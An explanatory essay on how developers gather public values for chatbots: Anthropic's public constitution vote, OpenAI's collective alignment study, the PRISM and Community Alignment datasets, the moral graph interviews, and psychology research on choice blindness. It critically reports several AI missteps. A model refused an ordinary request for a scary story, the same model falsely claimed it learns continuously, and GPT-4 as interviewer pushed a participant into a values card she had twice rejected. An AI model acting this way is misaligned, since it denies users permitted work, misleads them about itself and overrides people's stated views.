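Three consecutive principles in the public constitution can conflict. They tell the chatbot to choose the response that "least invades privacy", the one that is "as helpful to the user as possible", and the one least likely to let someone come to harm through inaction. Huang and colleagues say they didn't address conflicts between principles and left the trade-offs to the model. So on the questions that divide people most, the answer depends on the model's other training.

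The rule also favours vague statements. The public constitution asks for the response with "the most good qualities", the most "worthwhile" one and the most "acceptable" one. Hardly anyone would vote against these, but they offer little guidance.

Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly each statement divided the voters, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). The median was 0.25, and they suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". That seems optimistic because participants saw no examples of a chatbot applying a principle, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it.

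### Two constitutions compared

The team found roughly 50% overlap in concepts between the public's constitution and Anthropic's. The public's version emphasised objectivity, balance and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. More than half of the public's principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's focus on preventing bad behaviour.

Under four of Anthropic's principles, the model should avoid offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The American voters' constitution has no equivalent. The organisers' opening statements included one in favour of respecting non-Western perspectives, but it presumably scored below the cut-off. Americans can decide what they want from a chatbot, but people in other countries also use it.

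Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. American raters talked to both at once and chose the answers they preferred. The table shows the results as Elo scores, which are best known from chess.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
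| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Only the last row shows a possible difference. Huang and colleagues call the 22-point lead just statistically significant, though they label the score "harmfulness" in their table and treat it as harmlessness in their text. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. Even if the difference is real, most users would barely notice it, because a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

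The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question contains too little information. The improvement was especially large for disability and physical appearance. The public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement for disability.

On a set of opinion-poll questions, the public's model gave answers slightly less similar to Americans' than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, since the voters had asked for impartiality. A model can follow the public's wishes about how a chatbot should behave without matching the public's opinions.

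Some of the model's answers show how a short rule can go wrong. Voters approved a rule that became "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model refused a request for a very scary story about death. Voters also wanted the AI to learn from its mistakes, and when asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and said it was learning continuously. The other model correctly answered that it couldn't. The researchers wrote their prompts to bring out such differences, so the examples don't show how common these failures were.

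Nobody measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that research had still not established how closely such models follow any particular principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same database of prompts. It now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of the prompts. For example, a rule about disabled users would have little effect on training if none of the prompts involved disability.

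Technical settings that nobody voted on also had visible effects. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate and harmful previous responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to harmlessness data. That adjustment probably changed the experience of using the chatbot more than most of the 75 principles did.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than propose rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. In February 2025, OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies of about the same size.

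Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. Each prompt had four answers. OpenAI generated three to cover a range of realistic views and took the fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers and gave reasons.

OpenAI then compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a long document that most participants never saw. To do this, it built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that read the Spec and ranked the same answers according to it. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

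The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the ranker may have agreed with people partly because it had already learned what people like, whatever the Spec said. OpenAI admits that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker read the Spec. Asking the same model to rank the answers without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

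OpenAI used two methods to find changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read participants' judgments and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each draft. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the second method wouldn't work with a million participants, because a researcher couldn't read all their explanations.

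OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and declining others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified what the Spec already meant, while others changed a principle. The company was less willing to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, which take priority over the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports that the company updated its guidance on political content.

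OpenAI's main reason for caution was that people had judged one conversation at a time. A person may see nothing wrong with a persuasive political message written for one reader, but a company has to consider what happens when a campaign orders ten million. OpenAI also mentions people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. These concerns are sensible, but OpenAI could have raised them with the participants and asked them to rank the answers again. It didn't check its final proposals with them.

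A follow-up study on OpenAI's alignment blog reused the original prompts and collected more detail. After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). Unlike a vote on Polis, a rating records how much someone cares. Participants could also write their own criteria, but other participants didn't see them, so the study can't show whether a new idea had wider support.

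In March 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about AI. It highlights their hopes, such as curing diseases, and their fears, such as losing jobs. The company could use these results to decide what to work on, but they contain no instructions for Claude.

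### Datasets that record who said what

Both companies looked mainly for views that people shared. Two research projects linked each judgment to the person who made it, so researchers can study the disagreements.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first described themselves, their values and the behaviour they wanted from an AI system. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose, many of them controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A code links each rating to the rater's profile without giving their name.

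Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, but people disagreed widely about whether an AI system should reflect their own values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of this at 54 on average, and the ratings formed almost a bell curve around that average.

The best model also depended on whom the researchers asked. One model fell seven places in the ranking when they counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Some of these differences could come from the topics people raised, but religious and non-religious participants preferred different answers even when both asked whether God exists.

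In another test, Kirk and colleagues let small samples of participants choose one model for everybody, then calculated how well it suited the rest. When 100 white Americans chose, the model suited the American population as a whole at least as well as when a representative 100 chose, but it suited non-white participants less well. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice out of four.

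The 21 models are now obsolete. The participants were English-speaking online workers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and a broader sample would probably have disagreed more.

A later project at Meta found that such datasets can miss disagreement even when they include the right people. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, participants chose between answers that expressed different values. The researchers scored the choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression.

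People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the models' lowest scores.

This limits what developers can learn by asking people to compare a model's answers. When a model wrote four answers to a request, 60% to 80% of the sets contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed security values. Suppose all four answers tell the mother to talk to her son first. An annotator who thinks parents should check their children's phones can't choose an answer that reflects his view, so the data will show that he prefers whichever answer was least preachy.

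The researchers' remedy was to ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values, using GPT-4o in place of human judges. Training on ordinary answers barely changed the models, but those trained on the varied answers beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers, but not whether people would be happier with it.

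Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

| Project | People | What they judged | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 in the US | Written rules | Rules without broad support drop out |
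| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Four answers to a set prompt | OpenAI leaves it for later research |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Answers in their own conversations | Stays linked to each person's profile |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Four deliberately varied answers | Stays linked to each person, with at least ten on some prompts |

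Records like these let anyone apply a mean, a median or a majority rule afterwards and see whether the result changes. Anthropic and OpenAI published their data too, so outsiders can try a different cut-off on the votes from 2023. Detailed profiles put privacy at risk, though, particularly when people have discussed abortion or religion. Huang and colleagues avoided breaking down their votes by demographic group partly for this reason, so they can't say whether any group consistently lost.

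### Who has the final say

In both consultations, the company decided who could take part, what participants saw and what to do with the result. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project say they disclosed their judgment calls so that others could criticise them. They write that "reasonable people can disagree with our decisions" about which statements to remove.

That openness is useful, but it doesn't give voters any power. Neither company promised in advance to adopt whatever reached a set level of support, and Anthropic's staff still wrote most of the constitution it published in 2026. These were consultations, and it would be misleading to call a chatbot democratic because its developer held one.

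A developer has good reasons to keep a veto, as the example of mass political persuasion shows. But it could limit the veto by stating in advance which subjects are open to a vote and by publishing its reason each time it overrules a vote. It could also show voters how a model behaves under their rules before releasing it, so that the people who asked for a chatbot that isn't scary could say whether they meant to ban ghost stories.

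## The moral graph and whether people can state their values

The Americans who voted for the "least scary" answer never had a chance to explain what they meant. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get such explanations by having a chatbot interview people about hard cases and write a short description of what each person cares about. Then they asked other people which descriptions were wiser. They call the resulting map a moral graph. OpenAI supported the work, and Lowe did most of his work on it while employed there.

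### From an interview to a graph

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the method defines a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that matters to them for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value. Slogans such as "Abortion is murder" and single words such as "justice" don't count as values because they don't show what a person looks for when choosing.

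The procedure has six steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult request that a chatbot might receive. The trial offered three: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, then what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If she replies with a slogan, it can ask what good thing the slogan protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so.
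3. GPT-4 writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of the things she attends to. If an earlier participant's card seems to mean the same, the software shows her that one and asks how well it fits.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one card to another.
5. Each participant reads three stories and answers whether the person in each became wiser.
6. If a majority agrees, the graph gains an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with a context such as "when advising someone in distress".

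The cards can separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three versions of honesty. One person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to ways listeners could misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to herself. A vote on "The AI should be honest" would count all three as agreeing.

The second card counts as "wiser" if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the first, either because it clarifies what mattered about the first or because it balances that with something else. In one of the stories, the narrator believes in discipline until a conversation about astronomy leaves her reading for hours without effort. She concludes that curiosity leads to achievement more reliably than discipline.

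### Finding the wisest card

To choose a winning card for each context, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. In its usual form, a card's score is

score(*v*) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(*u*) / *n*(*u*)

The sum covers every card *u* with an arrow to *v*, and *n*(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*. A card therefore gains more from an arrow that starts at a high-scoring card. Suppose the mother's question produced these cards, among others:

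| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for danger | Three, from cards with none of their own | 0.53 |
| Be someone he would tell | One, from "Watch for danger" | 0.60 |
| Leave him room to grow | Two, from cards with none of their own | 0.41 |

"Be someone he would tell" wins with a single arrow, although nobody compared it with the three cards at the start of the chain. This only makes sense if a card wiser than "Watch for danger" is also wiser than any card that "Watch for danger" improved on. Klingefjord and colleagues found that this seems to hold for at least one step, and they think it needs more research.

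### The case against the average

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averages, popular votes and bridging, which favours statements that very different groups all support. One reason is that people often disagree because they live in different circumstances. A parent of one teenager and a parent of six may both have learned something true about privacy, and averaging their views would lose both lessons.

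They also argue that people's values improve as they meet new situations and notice what they had overlooked. Averaging combines the values of people who have learned something with those of people who haven't yet, so it yields "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

This is a strong objection to averaging, as the example of the abolitionists showed. But a change of mind isn't always an improvement. Suppose a father who trusted his daughter completely starts reading everything she writes after a stranger grooms one of her classmates online. He would probably say he had become wiser. A mother who stopped reading her son's messages after he found out she was doing it would probably say the same. Both accounts would be convincing, but their arrows in the moral graph would point in opposite directions.

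### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people through the survey company Prolific to match the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. After the software merged duplicates, the graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The researchers also ran two consultations on Polis, the website Anthropic had used, with 300 people in each. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on every question about whether people trusted the process and felt represented. But people may enjoy a conversation about themselves more than marking a list of strangers' statements, so the comparison doesn't isolate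 the effect of the graph.

One of the most striking results is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. According to the main text, the researchers showed people their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. According to an appendix, 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. The second claim is much stronger, because a person can accept that her card lost fairly without endorsing the winner.

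The researchers also wanted to know whether the graph would identify people with relevant experience without anyone naming them as experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, a participant mentioned having had one or considered it. The most common card among them, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these conversations. As the graph included more people's judgments, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, but it covers only one card on one question.

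Another test is less convincing. Participants saw a mixture of cards and chose those they thought would be wise to apply to their scenario. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that scenario and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply to new situations. But the cards may be so general that they fit a question about abortion as well as one about homework, a fault similar to the one the researchers find in the constitution Americans voted for. The software had also picked cards that resembled the participant's own, which made them more likely to seem relevant.

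Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial shows how people felt about the process, not how a chatbot trained on it would behave.

### Whose value is on the card?

The paper includes the full transcript of one interview, which shows how far the interviewer, GPT-4, can steer a participant. The interview began with the response about abortion that the researchers' software had rated the most ideological. The participant had written that the girl would be committing murder. GPT-4 asked the participant about her own life, and she described a pregnancy scare in college, when she would have had an abortion, and how her faith had matured since.

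GPT-4 then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The woman objected that she wanted this only for Christians, because helping Muslims or Buddhists follow their faiths would violate hers. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. Yet the interview had opened with a request that she help decide how ChatGPT should answer such questions in general, and her card went into the shared graph. She refused again, and GPT-4 repeated its explanation. She finally accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", a condition that the card omits.

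The tolerant card is probably better for other users. But the woman had stated her view clearly, and the interviewer replaced it with one she had twice rejected. If a developer wants to exclude religious intolerance, it should publish that limit instead of recording tolerance as her value.

GPT-4 can also influence the result through the stories, since it writes them to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to show other participants an equally persuasive story in which the narrator gives up curiosity for discipline. If a majority approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect how persuasively the story was written.

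Judgments of wisdom are still votes, because an arrow requires a majority. At three stories each, 500 people could make at most 1,500 judgments, so the 100 arrows rest on an average of at most 15 judgments each. Majority votes could create the same circles here as among the mother's three relatives. The trial produced only one small circle. The researchers take this as a sign that the graph is coherent, but the arrows connect at most about 3% of the possible pairs of cards, so circles had little chance to form.

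The method is a better kind of vote in one respect, because people have to consider someone else's reasons before they answer and can rank another person's value above their own. But it can't settle a real conflict of interests, and the researchers suggest ordinary voting or separate models for those cases. The son's interest in keeping his messages private and his mother's interest in reading them may well be such a conflict.

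### Defending an answer one never gave

Klingefjord and colleagues rely heavily on participants' approval of their cards. When they checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt the card represented them well, even though it had often come from someone else's interview. People may have shared those values, but psychologists have found that people will also accept and explain choices they didn't make.

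*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces the question to a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, "Telling more than we can know". In their best-known example, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

Later experimenters used magic tricks to swap what people had chosen. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such study, in which people chose the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained why while holding the photograph. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. This failure to notice is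 called choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the group judged abstract principles, and the other half judged current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning, while their ratings stayed the same. The experimenters then asked them to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had said.

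The main results were:

- 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed answers.
- 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know what that view had been.
- On average, an unnoticed reversal moved a person's opinion by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.
- People failed to notice 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9.

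Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice the reversals. They were more likely to notice if they felt strongly about the particular statement, and politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles.

These results don't show that people have no moral opinions. Participants detected nearly half of the reversals. Hall and colleagues suggest that the undetected ones may show some openness, since a reasonable person may see both sides of government surveillance. Participants also had no reason to suspect a trick, and most people who find their own pen mark beside a sentence will assume they meant it.

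Still, if people can defend the reverse of a view they expressed minutes earlier, as in the experiment, they may also approve a well-written card that is only roughly right. Researchers could measure this by showing some participants a card that contradicts their interview and counting how many accept it. Until someone does, 95% approval is weak evidence that the cards are accurate.

### Moral judgments without reasons

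Sometimes people are sure of a judgment but can't find a reason for it. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. They interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia about several stories. One, which *Stranger than Fiction* quotes, is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to make love once while on holiday. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

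Most of the students said it was wrong. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* explains that the experimenter then rejected their reasons one by one. If a student worried about deformed children, the experimenter pointed to the contraception. Eventually the students ran out of reasons. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from intuition and that people supply the reasons afterwards.

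The students also heard about a case of cannibalism. The researchers asked them to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign a paper giving the experimenter their soul after death. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected people to refuse both requests without being able to explain why. For contrast, they included the dilemma of Heinz, who must steal to save the life of someone he loves, because they expected students to reason about it calmly.

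This influential study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, note that for almost two decades it was the only evidence for dumbfounding.

Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged the idea of moral dumbfounding in 2015. They offered participants a list of possible reasons, based on harm or on social norms, and people readily endorsed them. When the researchers excluded everyone who had done so, dumbfounding effectively disappeared. On this view, people had reasons all along, but the experimenter refused to accept them. A participant can believe that sex between siblings is dangerous even if the couple in the story came to no harm, just as someone can condemn a drunk driver who got home safely.

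In reply, McHugh and colleagues argue that Royzman's team excluded too many people. They estimate that Royzman's criteria had a false exclusion rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% for their own. Some participants still counted as having no reason under McHugh's criteria, though dumbfounding may be rarer than early reports suggested. McHugh's measure is also conservative, because it counts only people who choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

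Choice blindness supports McHugh's point that a person who ticks a reason from a list may have adopted it on the spot. But Royzman is right that failing to defend a reason under hostile questioning doesn't prove that a person never had one. The experiments don't yet establish how often moral judgments lack reasons, but they do show that asking people for their reasons is an unreliable way to find out what produced a judgment.

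*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers an explanation that fits both sides' results fairly well. People learn that some acts are wrong without ever discussing why, because they usually react to a taboo with disgust and change the subject. As a result, they have much more practice condemning incest than explaining what is wrong with it.

The son could be in a similar position. If someone asks why his mother shouldn't read messages that contain nothing embarrassing, he may only be able to answer that they're his. A process that gives more weight to people with good explanations would favour his mother, who is older and has had more practice giving them.

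### Preferences made while answering

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff argued that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, so they may have no existing answer to report. Fischhoff titled a 1991 paper on the subject "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" In experiments by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing drew their attention to the odds, while pricing drew it to the money.

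Choice-blindness research also suggests that a preference constructed in answering a question can last afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which people came to like a rejected option more after they were given it as if they had chosen it.

The mother may never have considered whether a chatbot should help parents read their children's messages, but she has settled views about honesty and her son's safety. She has to construct her answer from values she already holds rather than invent it, and the first consideration someone mentions may affect that answer.

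Participants in the moral graph trial said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. The interview could have had this effect by helping them discover values they already held or by helping to create new ones. To distinguish the two, researchers could have a second interviewer, with different instructions, question the same people a few weeks later. Values that appear in both interviews are more likely to be the participant's own.

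### One word, several values

Even sincere and stable answers can mislead if people use the same word for different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) examined this in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, using the PRISM data, in which 1,500 people described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. A researcher read every response and labelled the values in it.

Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. No other value reached 25%. Most people who wanted truthfulness just asked for facts or accuracy, but those who explained themselves wanted different things:

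- Some wanted information from all sides, so that they could make up their own minds.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group wanted claims that had been through peer review or fact-checking.
- Others wanted unpopular truths without political correctness or censorship.

Many also wanted the system to admit when it was unsure. These requests can conflict. For example, a system that follows expert consensus on vaccine safety would disappoint someone who thinks experts suppress the truth. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed factually correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. A vote on "The AI should be truthful" would pass easily, but the developer would still have to choose among these definitions of truthfulness.

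On other subjects, people disagreed. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. People also attached conditions that a choice between two answers can't record, for example that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

The percentages are rough. When a second person independently labelled a tenth of the responses, the two labellers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The responses averaged 40 words and contained whatever came to mind first. Just 2% of people asked for privacy, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may care about things they don't mention because they take them for granted. A developer who used these percentages as weights would give the son's main concern almost no weight.

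The two researchers also checked facts in 50 of the conversations. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. These users may well have wanted the truth but been unable to recognise it. This gives developers a reason to keep what people ask for separate from what they choose, because a reward model trained on those two choices learns to prefer errors the users didn't ask for.

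### What this means for each source of values

An advantage of learning from behaviour is that people don't need to explain their values. A son can show that he values privacy by turning his phone face down when his mother comes in. But behaviour also reflects habits and mistakes, so a developer usually still has to ask people which of their choices they regret.

People can also rate or compare answers without explaining their choices, but some projects, such as OpenAI's consultation, collect explanations anyway. The research on choice blindness suggests that the reasons people give may not be what led them to their rankings, so they are poor evidence of causes, though they can still be good arguments.

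The same distinction helps with collected text. Web pages and books contain only what someone managed to put into words, so they cover disputed subjects well but leave out much of what people find too obvious or too shameful to discuss. An AI system that learned about incest from text would find much condemnation and comparatively little explanation, but it shouldn't conclude that the condemnation is baseless. Where people do give reasons, the system can assess them without knowing whether they were the writer's real motives.

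Voting on short statements takes the least effort from participants, but developers learn the least from it about what participants meant. Developers can learn more from interviews, though the interviewer has more influence. A developer could reduce that influence by using several interviewers, keeping the participant's own words beside the card and letting her reject the card entirely. The woman in the transcript could then have submitted her own sentence, and anyone who wanted to exclude it would have had to give a reason.

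### Present values or extrapolated ones

If people's answers are so easily confused, a powerful AI system might do better to work out what they would want after thinking carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed this in the early 2000s and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The system would follow what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act only where these wishes agree.

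The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition as an alternative. His system would gather people's current values and combine them into a consistent set that stays as close as possible to the originals. It wouldn't try to predict what people would think if they were wiser.

In the mother's case, the first system would predict what she would decide if she knew everything about her son's life and had unlimited time to think. The second would start from what she, her son and everyone else value today.

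Yudkowsky's proposal handles mistakes that most people share, such as accepting slavery, better because people might have rejected slavery if they had known more about the lives of the enslaved. The proposal also doesn't depend on how well people can explain their values.

Nobody can check the prediction, because there is no wiser humanity to ask. The result also depends on what counts as knowing more or growing up well. People who read the same arguments in a different order may reach different conclusions, and the system would have to decide which order was right. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the proposal treats people as black boxes, with the AI guessing their wishes from outside. If the AI guesses wrongly, people may not find out until it has acted.

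Goertzel's system is easier to check, because people can be shown the combined values and asked whether they recognise their own. However, the clipboard experiment suggests that some people would accept values they don't hold. His approach also needs a rule for resolving contradictions, and any such rule leaves out somebody's view. Most seriously, it would give people's current errors as much authority as their insights.

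The moral graph is a compromise between the two. It starts with values people hold now and looks for improvements, but people judge each improvement separately. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a far more capable AI could extend the graph by proposing new cards and arrows for humans to check. People could then inspect the extrapolation, provided that they can judge the proposals and aren't just responding to a good story, which an AI capable of finding wiser values would probably also be very good at writing.

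Current opinion is therefore a poor final standard for what is right, but developers should still get people's agreement before an AI acts on a prediction about what those people would think if they were wiser. An AI might predict that the mother, after years of reflection, would leave the phone alone. It can tell her so and give its reasons, including what her son stands to lose. She may find them convincing, or she may know something about her son that the AI didn't consider.
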